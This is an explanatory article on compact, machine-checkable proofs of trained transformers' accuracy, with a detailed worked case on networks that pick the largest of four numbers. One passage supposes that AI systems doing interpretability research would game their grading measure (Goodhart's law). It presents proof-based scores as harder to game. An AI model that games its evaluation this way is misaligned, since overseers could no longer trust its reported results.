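# Compact Formal Proofs of Neural Network Behavior as Checkable Interpretability Results

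## Explaining a neural network, and the difficulty of checking the explanation

A compact proof is a mathematical guarantee about one particular trained neural network, e.g., that it gives the right answer on at least 95% of all possible inputs. A computer can check the proof with far less computation than it would need to run the network on every input. This is possible because the proof uses an explanation of how the network works. Researchers first study the network's internal calculations, then use what they find to deal with many inputs at once. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) and tried it on very small networks that pick the largest of several numbers.

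The method draws its explanations from mechanistic interpretability, which has no settled way to tell whether an explanation is complete. It also draws on formal verification, which provides guarantees, but mostly about properties much narrower than overall performance.

### The parts of a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple arithmetic. Its weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are the intermediate results, which vary with the input. A forward pass is one run of the calculation from input to output. The networks discussed here are transformers, the type behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

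A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, such as pieces of words in a language model or whole numbers in a toy example. A table of weights, the embedding, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each position in the sequence as then carrying a running vector called the residual stream. Every component reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. Apart from a rescaling step that such accounts usually set aside, the final vector is the sum of the embedding vector and every component's output. A last table of weights, the unembedding, converts the final vector into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

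An attention head is the component that moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one position's query with its own key or an earlier position's key gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. If one position receives most of the weight, researchers say the head attends to it.

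In each attention head, the weight matrices Q, K and V produce the queries, keys and values, and O writes the result back to the residual stream. Since Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), interpretability researchers have commonly grouped these matrices in pairs. The QK circuit governs which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit governs what it outputs from them. If we ignore token order, the QK circuit in a network with a single attention layer is the matrix product EQKᵀEᵀ, where E is the embedding. Its entry in row a, column b is the score (before scaling and softmax) with which token a, as the query, attends to token b. The OV circuit is EVOU, where U is the unembedding. Its entry in row b, column c is what full attention to token b would add to the logit of token c. Researchers can compute both matrices from the weights alone, without running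 the network on any input.

The other main component is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number to get the activations of its neurons, and multiplies those activations by a second matrix. In the simplest case the function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is easy to compute but awkward to reason about, because applying it to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each term and then adding. With contributions of 3 and −2, ReLU of the total is 1, but applying ReLU to each contribution and adding the results gives 3. An analyst who understands each contribution separately therefore still has to work out how the neuron responds to them together.

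### What a circuit claim asserts

Developers design a neural network's training procedure but not the calculation that results from it, which mechanistic interpretability tries to explain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting explanations as "intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications" of the network's opaque details. Faithfulness and simplification are in some tension, because a simplification leaves things out, and calling it faithful asserts that the omissions make no difference.

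Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to trace. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. They found that 12 nodes (such as single neurons or attention channels) and 9 connections suffice to do this almost perfectly. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive at an opening quote of either kind, and a second is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

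A circuit claim is the assertion that a named set of parts, each with a specified role, together produce a certain behavior, and that the rest of the network does not matter for the task. It is fairly easy to illustrate what the named parts do with examples. Most of the difficulty in testing comes from the claim about the rest of the network, which covers thousands of other parts.

### Ablation and causal scrubbing

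The usual test is ablation. Researchers replace the activations of some part of the network with values that carry no information about the current input, run the rest of the forward pass as normal, and measure how performance changes. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, and mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation and found that the network still did the task when they ablated every node outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit's few nodes.

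The result can take the form of a score. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network M as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is average performance, m(C) is the performance with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is the performance with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole network. Real circuits tend to fall short of this. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behavior, and parts outside it may handle edge cases.

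A known defect of zero and mean ablation is that they can set an activation to a value it never normally takes. For example, if an activation is always close to 5 and later layers rely on it as a constant, it carries no information about the input, yet setting it to zero may severely disrupt the network. Partly for this reason, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) replaces an activation with the one that the same part of the network produces on a different, randomly chosen input. The replacement is a value that the part actually produces, but it no longer depends on the current input.

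Causal scrubbing applies this kind of replacement to a whole explanation at once. The researcher first writes the network as a graph of computations, writes the explanation as a second and simpler graph, and states which node of the one corresponds to which node of the other. Redwood Research illustrates the procedure with a network that receives three numbers and has to report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and the third number and part C are irrelevant. The test then runs from the output backwards:

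1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is "true".
2. For D, draw another input with the same combined answer, say (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, D's activation on this input is as good as the original one.
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number exceeds 3, e.g., (4, 1, 2). For B, draw one that agrees with it on the second number, e.g., (9, 2, 5). For C, draw any input at all.
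4. Inside A, take the second and third numbers from random inputs too, since only the first should matter there. Do the same for B with the first and third.
5. Compute D from this patchwork of activations, and score the output against the correct answer for the reference input.
6. Repeat over many reference inputs and compare the average with the original network's performance.

If the explanation is right, the patchwork should perform about as well as the untouched network, but it often does not. Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the network's performance, and the full, more specific version recovered 72%. Redwood also tested the standard account of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current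 token and predict that the token that followed it will come next again. This account recovered 35%, and the figure rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to flow along several additional paths.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later commented on the post that few people had adopted the method, partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he thought they were. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. Another commenter replied that the published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. Gao and colleagues concede that their unusually clean circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing".

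### Why a passed test leaves room for omissions

A high score would not prove that the explanation is correct either. Ablation and causal scrubbing both measure average performance on a sample of inputs, so they miss any mechanism that matters only on inputs outside the sample. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a part that appears necessary on one distribution of inputs might not be necessary on another, where some other part might compensate for its loss. The score also depends on the choice of replacement values. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work by Miller and colleagues in which the faithfulness scores of circuits changed substantially with the method of ablation.

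Redwood Research describes a subtler failure. Suppose a network relies on a shortcut that works on most inputs, and other parts of the network suppress the shortcut where it would fail. On a dataset where the shortcut always works, those parts only hurt performance. An explanation that omits them will score better than it should, which can hide that the researcher missed another mechanism. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, so a detector of one can be mistaken for a detector of the other. Sharkey and colleagues list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false, and cases in which different research teams explained the same behavior differently.

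Gross and colleagues' work shows that a good ablation result is far from a guarantee. In their networks, one component of the attention scores depends on the positions of the tokens, which should not matter for finding the largest number. Setting that component to zero moved average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. This is about as strong as ablation evidence gets, but it only shows that the networks work without the component. A proof about the original networks, which still contain it, must bound the damage its actual values could do on any input.

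### Local and global guarantees

Bounds of this kind come from formal verification, which aims to prove that a system meets a precise specification. For neural networks, the specification has usually been local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change the network's label. Given an input x, such as a photograph that the network labels correctly, and a small distance ε, the theorem is that the network gives the same label to every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

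In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, podcast host Daniel Filan and his guest summarize the older techniques as interval propagation and case analysis. Interval propagation replaces each number in the forward pass with a range. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at the input (1, 3), and each coordinate may move by 0.1. Then 2x₁ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, x₂ lies between 2.9 and 3.1, and the difference lies between −1.3 and −0.7. The neuron therefore always outputs zero, and the verifier can use that fact in the next layer. If the range had included zero, the verifier would have had to use a looser range or handle "neuron on" and "neuron off" as separate cases, and each additional neuron like this can double the number of cases. These techniques require knowing the network's architecture and weights, but not what it has learned to do.

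A local result covers only the inputs near one particular input, and it can be true even if the network's answer there is wrong. Compact proofs concern global claims, e.g., that a trained network correctly names the largest of four numbers on at least 95% of all possible sequences. With 64 possible values for each number, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. Gross and colleagues also distinguish their aim, a bound for one fixed set of weights, from the statistical bounds of learning theory, which concern what a training procedure tends to produce.

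For a proof about millions of cases, it matters who or what checks the steps. A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Coq (now Rocq), in which a person or another program writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a fixed rule, and rejects the proof if any step fails. A reader who trusts that core does not need to follow the argument or trust its author, but she still has to read the theorem to see whether it states what she wanted to know. The author may well be a machine. Anthropic reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Gross belongs to the team that develops Coq, though he and his colleagues wrote the general part of their 2024 argument on paper.

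### Two reasons to want such proofs

One of the two reasons Gross gave Filan for the effort is that a proof has to deal with every edge case, including those that no sample of test inputs would reveal. Filan objected that someone who fears rare disasters will care little about overall accuracy, since a bound of 95% allows any sort of failure on the other 5%. Gross answered that the same proof strategies work if one gives dangerous inputs more weight, or tries to prove that no input fails, but he conceded that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

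The other reason concerns automation. If AI systems are to do interpretability research, someone has to grade their work, and a powerful optimizer tends to find ways to score well on a measure without delivering what the measure was for (Goodhart's law). Gross's example is an OpenAI project in which one language model labeled the neurons of another. He liked the work but found it hard to say how far anyone should trust the labels. A proof can be graded on its length and on how close its bound comes to the network's true performance. As a target for an optimizer, it has one clear advantage over ablation scores, because if the proof is valid, a mistaken explanation can weaken the bound or lengthen the proof but cannot push the bound above the true performance. Gross told Filan that the compact proofs project began with the wish for guarantees and became a way of measuring explanations because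 proofs about networks are so hard to get.

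## What a compact proof is

### The theorem

The proofs that Gross and colleagues introduced all establish a theorem of the same form. Let M be the trained network, D a probability distribution over pairs of an input t and its correct label l, and f a function that scores the network's output against the label. The network's true performance, written s̄, is its average score over pairs from D. The theorem is that this average is at least some number b:

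s̄ = E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b.

If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is accuracy. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, D gives equal probability to each of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. A bound of b = 0.95 then means the network is right on at least 15,938,356 of them. Other choices of f also work, such as the log-loss, which also depends on how confident the network is in the right answer. But someone has to define f exactly, which is much harder for "gives safe advice" than for "names the largest number".

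The choice of D also matters. A network with 95% accuracy over all sequences could be wrong on every sequence whose numbers are all below 30, since these make up only 4.8% of the total. Gross's remedy of giving some inputs more weight is easy to apply, because the proofs bound performance on many separate groups of inputs before combining the results. But the new bound may be loose if the proof used little computation on the groups that now have the most weight.

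### The computation and the argument

A proof of this theorem has two parts. The certificate computation, C, is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The soundness argument, Q, shows by ordinary mathematics that, for any network M′ of the same architecture, C(M′) is no greater than the true performance of M′. Running C on the weights of the actual network, M, gives the bound b = C(M). The whole proof consists of Q and the trace of that run, which is a record of every step.

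Brute force is the simplest example. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides about the project, gives its C as a few lines of Python that run the network on every possible sequence, count the outputs that equal the maximum, and divide by the number of sequences. The slides leave Q as an exercise, but it takes only one line because C's output is the accuracy by definition. For the network in the slides, C returns 0.9973.

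In more interesting proofs, researchers design C around an explanation of the network, but no step of Q assumes that the explanation is true. If C relies on a network attending mostly to the largest number, running it on a network that attends mostly to the smallest will produce a low bound, perhaps zero, but still a valid one. Researchers can therefore write Q once and reuse it. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points and ran the same programs on all of them.

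### What counts as length

The length of a proof is the amount of computation needed to run C. Gross and colleagues leave out Q because its size stays the same regardless of the network's size, while C usually must read all the weights at least once. Even their toy network has 8,320 weights, and a language model has billions. They report the computation in two ways, as asymptotic complexity (how it grows with the size of the vocabulary, the input and the network) and as a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs).

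A proof's compactness depends on how long it takes to check, not on the number of words or symbols on the page. "C(M) = 0.9973, by computation" is short, but checking it requires running the network 16.8 million times. Gross and colleagues therefore require a proof system in which the time to check a proof is proportional to its length. For systems without this property, including those that allow steps of the form "by computation", the right measure is the length of the checking process.

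"Compact" therefore means quick to check, though the proof may be hard to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. Gross told Filan that he and his colleagues likewise don't count the time they spend studying a network or the computation used to find useful ingredients for the proof. For example, some of their proofs use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple components. They count only the computation needed to verify that the components have the required form and add up to the original matrix.

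This rule makes sense if the aim is to grade explanations, since taking a long time to find an explanation doesn't make it worse. But it means a compact proof may not save any computation overall. In a later proposal of Gross's for language models, researchers first run the network on the whole dataset and record its activations, which alone takes as much computation as brute force. The proof saves computation for whoever checks it afterwards. Someone who only wants to know the accuracy of the four-number network is better off using brute force, which takes about a minute and a half.

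A proof is also scored on its tightness, b/s̄, which is 1 if the bound b equals the true performance s̄. The 151 networks have an average accuracy of 0.9992, so a bound of 0.95 on a typical one has a tightness of about 0.951. Calculating s̄ exactly requires brute force, which is infeasible for longer sequences. For those, Gross and colleagues estimated s̄ from a sample, so the tightness is also an estimate, although the bound is still proven.

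### The baseline

We can prove something about a network without understanding it. Without running it, we know that its accuracy is at least 0%. If we run it on one sequence and it gives the right answer, we have proved that its accuracy is at least 1/16,777,216, or about 0.000006%. If we run it on half of the sequences, the highest lower bound we can prove is 50%, because the network might fail on every sequence we have not checked. Running it on all of them gives the true accuracy.

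Filan thought the bound would grow linearly like this only if the network were perfect, but Gross pointed out that the prover can choose which inputs to include. The work of finding the proof does not count, so the prover can include only inputs the network gets right, and the bound then rises at the full rate until it reaches the true accuracy. For a network that is 99.92% accurate, this happens after about 16,763,800 inputs, and the remaining 13,400 or so do not raise the bound.

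This standard is very different from the one we apply to ordinary tests. If a network gave the right answer on 1,000 randomly chosen sequences, most people would conclude that its accuracy is above 99%, and they would very probably be right. But those runs prove only that its accuracy is at least 0.006%.

In their slides for the 2024 NeurIPS conference, Gross and colleagues plot the bound against the computation needed to check it. Their baseline is the line from 0% with no computation to the true accuracy with as much computation as brute force. They hypothesize that understanding the network's structure makes it possible to get above this line. An explanation deserves credit only to the extent that it does this. A proof can be far above the line. One of theirs for the four-number task establishes an accuracy of about 95% with roughly one four-millionth of the computation brute force needs,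 which is enough to run the network on about four sequences.

No explanation could reach the ideal corner of the plot, where a perfect bound takes no computation. Gross thinks that with about as much compute as one forward pass, the best anyone can do is run the network on one input and count that input toward the bound. Each proof length must have a best possible bound, but nobody knows what it is. The plot therefore shows the improvement over knowing nothing, but not how much of the possible improvement the researchers have achieved.

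### Assuming the worst about the unexplained part

To get above the baseline, a prover has to establish something about inputs that the network hasn't been run on. Gross and colleagues do this by separating the part of the calculation they can explain from the rest, and then assuming the worst about the rest by replacing its activations with whichever of their possible values hurt performance most. They call this replacement pessimal ablation.

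Suppose that, on some group of inputs, the explained part of a network gives the correct answer a logit 5 points higher than that of any wrong answer, and that C can prove from the weights that the rest of the network raises or lowers each logit by at most 2 points. In the worst case, the correct answer loses 2 points and a wrong answer gains 2, which leaves a lead of 1, so the network is right on the whole group. If the rest could change each logit by 3 points, the lead might turn into a deficit of 1, and C would have to count the whole group as wrong, even if the two worst changes never happen on the same input. Mean ablation would show no problem in either case if the changes average out to zero.

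One benefit of a proof is that leaving something out of the explanation can never improve the bound, because the bound must hold even when the omitted parts take their worst values. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, an omission can improve the score.

The drawback is that much of the work goes into ruling out things that don't happen. Gross compares it to explaining how a person grows. One would have to describe the processes of growth, and also list all the poisons that could kill the person, some of them lethal in tiny doses, and show that nothing in the body acts like any of them. He thinks mechanistic interpretability researchers spend little time on such questions.

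### Letting a few cases stand for many

If a prover had to search through every input to find the worst case, she would be back to brute force. She therefore replaces the original problem with an easier one, called a relaxation, whose worst case is no better than the real one. In Gross and colleagues' version, this works as follows for each group of inputs:

1. Define a set of relaxed inputs, and a score h on them that is easy to compute.
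2. Show that for every real input t there is a relaxed input t′ with f(l, M(t)) ≥ h(t′), so that the network does at least as well on the real input as h indicates.
3. Find a small set of boundary cases, and show that if h is at least b on all of these, it is at least b on every relaxed input.
4. Compute h on the boundary cases only.

The first three steps are part of Q, and the last is part of C. The researchers search for the worst case once, on paper, for all possible weights, whereas most optimization software searches each time it runs. C then only inserts the actual weights into the few candidates that remain. The overall bound is the sum of the groups' bounds, each multiplied by its group's probability.

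In an example from the code in Topos Institute's slides, the sequences end in 20, one of the first three numbers is 50, and the other two are smaller than 50. The 50 can go in 3 places and each smaller number can take 50 values, so there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences. Q shows that if the network succeeds when both smaller numbers are A, and also when both are B, then it succeeds on any mixture of A and B. So C only has to check the 50 cases in which the two smaller numbers are the same, assuming the worst order in each. If the network passes in 45 of these cases, C counts 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences as correct. It counts the other 1,425 as wrong, though the network may well get many of them right.

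A relaxed input can be one that the network could never receive. To handle the effects of token order, Gross and colleagues calculate the positions' contribution to the output as if the head gave all its attention to the worst position, and they calculate the tokens' contribution with attention spread out as usual. No actual sequence makes the network do both, but the result is still a valid limit on what any sequence can do.

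A relaxation can easily be too loose. The output of an attention head is a weighted average, which is never worse than its worst term, so we can get a bound with very little compute by assuming that the head puts all its weight on the worst token. But the resulting bound on accuracy is 0%, because a head that puts no weight on the largest number can't output it. Gross and colleagues therefore had to find a narrower range of weightings that still includes everything the network can actually do but has a worst case that is easy to compute.

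### Three things one might compress

Gross describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of compression, and proof length as a way to measure how much compression a researcher has achieved. Compact proofs shorten the record of all the calculations that a network performs when it runs on every input. One could instead look for a shorter description of the network's weights, or of its behavior, meaning which output goes with which input. Gross gives two examples of what goes wrong with these alternatives.

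An "explanation" that consists of the whole network passes causal scrubbing perfectly, because if every part matters in full detail, the test has nothing to replace. Penalizing explanations for their size, for instance by counting their nodes, is the obvious remedy, but it depends on how nodes are defined. Researchers who are free to choose the nodes can choose a single one that runs the whole network, while requiring nodes to correspond to the network's own components prevents researchers from dividing up the calculation in a more natural way.

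Filan suggested measuring an explanation by its compressed file size. Gross replied with his other example. Suppose a network always finds the largest number. "It computes max" is then a complete description of its behavior, and about as short as a description can be. But it doesn't explain how the network's weights produce the right answers, and it would equally fit any other network that does the task perfectly.

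Neither example gets any credit when we score length and tightness together. If the explanation is the whole network, C has to run the network on every input, so the bound is perfectly tight but the proof is as long as brute force. If the explanation is "it computes max", the prover still has to show that this is true of the given weights, and the phrase doesn't help her do that. She can run the network on every input, run it on some of them, or settle for a bound of 0%, and all of these options are on the baseline.

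A larger network can have a shorter record. Gross imagines replacing part of a network with a much wider version in which only a few neurons are active on any one input. The new version has more weights but needs less calculation per input. He makes a similar point about the language model DeepSeek-V3, which has 600–700 billion parameters by his rough figures but uses only a fraction of them at a time. Even a brute-force proof about it should be about as long as one about an ordinary model with 40 billion parameters.

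A loop is the opposite, a short program with a long computation. The brute-force C is a loop of a few lines that runs 16.8 million forward passes. To shorten the record of a loop, one has to know something about its result that removes the need to go through every step. For instance, adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one takes about a million additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the total in three operations.

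This came up when Filan asked about AI systems that solve problems by thinking very hard. Perhaps the best explanation of such a system is that it searches through a huge number of possibilities and keeps what works. That explanation fits in one sentence, but the record still includes all of the searching. Gross answered that if we had a compact proof about such a system, we would also have a far better general understanding of how optimizers work than we do now.

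### How hard the score is to game

Gross told Filan that he had extreme cases like these in mind when he developed the approach. Either proof length or tightness would be worthless as a measure on its own, because the shortest proof establishes a bound of only 0% and the tightest is brute force. A prover can only make a proof both short and tight by finding a regularity in the network's calculations that holds for many inputs at once.

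This argument applies only to a fixed theorem, because a prover who could choose f and D could choose an easy theorem. The score also consists of two numbers, with no set way to weigh one against the other. If one proof is shorter and another is tighter, we can't say which reflects the better explanation, unless a third proof is both shorter and tighter than one of them.

A more awkward problem is that a prover can get a tighter bound by improving her algebra. In the proofs Gross has worked on, most of the effort went into bounding the difference between an idealized network and the real one. He agreed with Filan that this work is fiddly and somewhat lacking in insight, and said the same techniques carried over almost unchanged between tasks. A better inequality for products of matrices would improve the scores of many proofs, even if no one learned anything new about what a particular network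 does.

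## A worked case: a transformer that picks the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues use the name Max-of-K for the task of picking the largest number in a sequence of length K. They chose it as the simplest setting for testing whether anyone can reason about a network with less computation than running it on every input. With K = 4, brute force was still feasible, so they could compare each proven bound with the exact accuracy. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, supported the project and has also shared a draft heuristic explanation of the same network, which is meant to give an estimate instead of a guarantee.

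### The network

Each of the 151 networks is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It has a vocabulary of 64 numbers and a 32-entry vector at each position. Each network trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences, in under an hour on an ordinary processor. The networks' average accuracy is 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015.

The network gives its answer at the last position. Gross's seminar slides, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, show the result for the input 40, 62, 3, 0. The network predicts 62 because its logit, 32.6, is the highest. The logits for 61 and 63 are 16.8 and 0.6.

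The model has a single layer, so only two routes lead from the input to the logits. One goes through the attention head, and the other, the direct path, takes the last number's vector straight to the unembedding. The head's attention scores and outputs each split into a part that depends on the numbers and a part that depends on their positions. Multiplying out the weights therefore gives five tables: two for attention, two for the head's output and one for the direct path. These tables are enough to calculate the logits for any sequence with a few lookups and a softmax.

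### How it finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and then checked its main features on all 151. They began with the QK circuit, here a 64 × 64 table whose rows stand for the last number. Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of rank-one components, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The largest component has a singular value, or strength, of about 7,800 and the next largest about 13, so one component accounts for almost the whole table.

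That component's column is nearly constant, with every entry close to 1/8, so the attention scores hardly depend on the last number. The entries in its row rise steadily as the number goes from 0 to 63, so the head attends more to larger numbers. On average, the score rises by 1.236 each time the number increases by 1. Softmax weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so each increase multiplies a number's attention by e^1.236, or about 3.44.

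Suppose the largest number appears once and the other three numbers are all smaller by g. The largest number's share of the attention is then

3.44^g / (3.44^g + 3).

This is 53% if the others are one smaller, 80% if they are two smaller and 93% if they are three smaller.

The OV circuit copies the number the head attends to. In its table, each number's effect on its own logit (the diagonal entry) is on average 21.7 higher than the other entries in the same row. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, where some other entry in the row is larger than the diagonal one. This rarely affects the answer, because only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences, about one in 7,000, consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

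Combining the two circuits shows which sequences are hard. Assume for simplicity that every diagonal entry is exactly 21.7 above the rest of its row. If the other three numbers are all one smaller than the maximum, the head puts the right answer ahead of the runner-up by only 21.7 × (0.534 − 0.466), or about 1.5. If they are all two smaller, the lead is about 12.9. Entries in the direct path's table have an average size of about 2.5, so the direct path could in principle overturn the smaller lead but not the larger one. Near ties are also a problem for the shorter proofs.

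The two position tables matter even less. Position changes an attention score by about 0.31 on average, a quarter of the effect of one step in size.

### Brute force and how the operations were counted

Let v be the size of the vocabulary, k the length of the sequence and d the width of the network. The brute-force proof covers vᵏ sequences, and each forward pass takes on the order of vkd operations, so the total grows as vᵏ⁺¹kd.

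For v = 64, k = 4 and d = 32, this formula gives 2³⁷, but Gross and colleagues report 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, about a thousand times as many. They got this count by running their code on placeholder arrays that have a shape but no contents, and adding up the operations each step would need. Such formulas leave out constant factors, so some difference is normal. The counts for the cubic and sub-cubic proofs are also higher than their formulas give, by a factor of about ten.

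A factor of a thousand is harder to account for. A plain forward pass uses most of the 8,320 weights once at each of the four positions, with one multiplication and one addition each time. That is roughly 2¹⁶ operations per sequence, or 2⁴⁰ for all the sequences. Gross and colleagues do not itemize the rest of the operations they report for brute force. The difference affects how impressive the shorter proofs look. The cubic proof takes 2²⁵ FLOPs, which is one four-millionth of the reported brute-force figure but only about one 33,000th of 2⁴⁰. It takes as much computation as running the network on four sequences by the reported figure, or about 500 by the lower one. Still, checking 500 sequences by brute force would prove an accuracy of only 0.003%.

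### The cubic proof

The cubic proof is named for the computation it requires, which grows as v³k². The network is right if every wrong answer has a lower logit than the right one, so the proof checks this for each combination of largest number, last number and wrong answer. For each combination, the direct path contributes a single known value to the comparison, and the proof replaces the positions' contribution to the output with its worst possible value. The remaining contribution comes from the numbers themselves and is a weighted average over the four positions.

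This average is what makes it possible to check a few sequences in place of many. Let u be the amount by which full attention to a given number would favor the wrong answer over the right one, with the direct path's and the positions' contributions added in. Let a be the number's attention score. The softmax divides by a positive total, which cannot change the sign of the result, so the right answer beats the wrong one exactly when

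Σ eᵃu < 0,

where the sum has one term for each position.

Because each number has its own term, mixtures don't need a separate check. Suppose the largest number and the last number together contribute −10, each A contributes 3, and each B contributes 4. If the two remaining numbers are both A, the total is −4. If they are both B, the total is −2. With one A and one B, the total is −3, halfway between the other two. So if the network rejects the wrong answer for two As and for two Bs, it also rejects it for one of each.

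Position also affects attention, which complicates this slightly because the same number counts for more in some positions than in others. Gross and colleagues prove a version that allows for this. They show that replacing B with A and replacing A with B always move the score in opposite directions (or leave it unchanged), so the worst sequence is never a mixture. They also prove that if the positions are ranked by how much attention they attract, some worst order keeps equal numbers next to each other in that ranking. The program therefore has to try only two orders, one with the largest number in the least favored positions and one with it in the most favored.

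The remaining sequences, which Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Each of the three has up to 64 possible values, and there are up to four possibilities for how many times the third appears. This gives at most 64³ × 4 = 1,048,576 cases, the figure in Gross's slides.

There are only 16 times fewer cases than sequences. Most of the saving comes from doing less computation for each case. The certificate computation multiplies out the five tables once and stores other intermediate results that many cases share, so a new case needs little more than a softmax over four numbers. In the formulas, the computation per case falls from vkd = 8,192 to k = 4.

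The resulting bound averages 0.9531 across the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. This small spread suggests that the networks all learned much the same mechanism.

### Getting below cubic cost

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to avoid going through every combination of three numbers. They also had to avoid doing 64 operations for each combination of two, which would take just as much computation. To avoid both, they needed the finding that attention rises with the size of the number.

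The sub-cubic proofs require every number other than the maximum to be at least g smaller than it, and assume that attending to any of these numbers does as much damage as attending to the worst of them. This avoids checking each smaller number separately. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, full attention to a smaller number can favor a wrong answer by about 43 points in a typical bad case, while full attention to the maximum usually favors the right answer by at least 7. But attention to a smaller number shrinks by a factor of 3.44 with each step of distance. Relative to the maximum's contribution, the 43 points become about 12.5 at a distance of one, 3.6 at two, 1.1 at three and 0.3 at four. From a distance of about three, it makes little difference which smaller number the head attends to, so assuming the worst case weakens the proof only slightly.

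The prover can choose a different g for each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers. The simplest way to find good values takes longer than brute force, but the proof only has to include and verify the chosen values. In the closely studied network, the smallest gaps that its actual behavior allows are mostly between 1 and 5. Using these gaps leaves out about 6.9% of sequences, in which some number is too close to the maximum. Gross and colleagues sketched a way to recover some of these near ties but did not implement it.

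The prover can also reduce computation by separating terms that depend on different numbers. The direct path depends on the last number and the wrong answer, while the OV circuit's main contribution depends on the largest number and the wrong answer. Adding the two for every combination takes 64³ = 262,144 additions. The prover can instead find the direct path's worst value for each wrong answer, which takes 64² steps, and add it to the OV contribution for each possible largest number, which takes another 64², for a total of 8,192 steps.

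Taking the worst value of each contribution before combining them requires even less computation, but the two worst values may belong to different wrong answers. No real sequence combines them in that case, so the resulting bound can be extremely loose.

### The mean+diff trick

Gross and colleagues deal with this problem by what they call the mean+diff trick. Suppose we want the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) without going through all combinations of x, y and z. Here is an example in which f happens not to depend on x:

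| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | 10 ± 1, depending on z |
| y = 1 | 10 | 0 ± 1, depending on z |

For either value of y, the sum is 10 ± 1, so its true minimum is 9. Minimizing the two functions separately gives 0 for f (at y = 0) and −1 for g (at y = 1), so the lower bound is −1. This bound is valid but nearly useless, because it relies on y being 0 and 1 at the same time.

The trick is to split g into its average over z and the deviation from that average. The average is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. Adding it to f gives 10 in both cases, so the minimum of this part is 10. The deviation is never below −1. Together they give 9, which is the true minimum. In general,

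min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)],

where ḡ(y) is the average of g over z. Each minimum on the right involves only two variables.

The inequality holds for any f and g, but it is tight only if g varies little with z. If g varies a lot, the result can be worse than minimizing separately. In the Max-of-K networks, the direct path mostly adds the same bias toward large numbers whatever the last number is, so an average over last numbers captures most of it. The prover uses this interpretation to choose which variable to average over.

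On the 151 networks, the trick raises the average sub-cubic bound from 0.349 to 0.702. Both versions take about 2²¹ FLOPs, one sixteenth as many as the cubic proof.

### Avoiding matrix multiplication

The sub-cubic proofs still multiply out large tables, and the number of operations this takes grows as v²d. This seems wasteful because the QK circuit is so close to rank one. A prover can calculate the rank-one part exactly in few operations and then bound the remainder. She can treat the direct path the same way.

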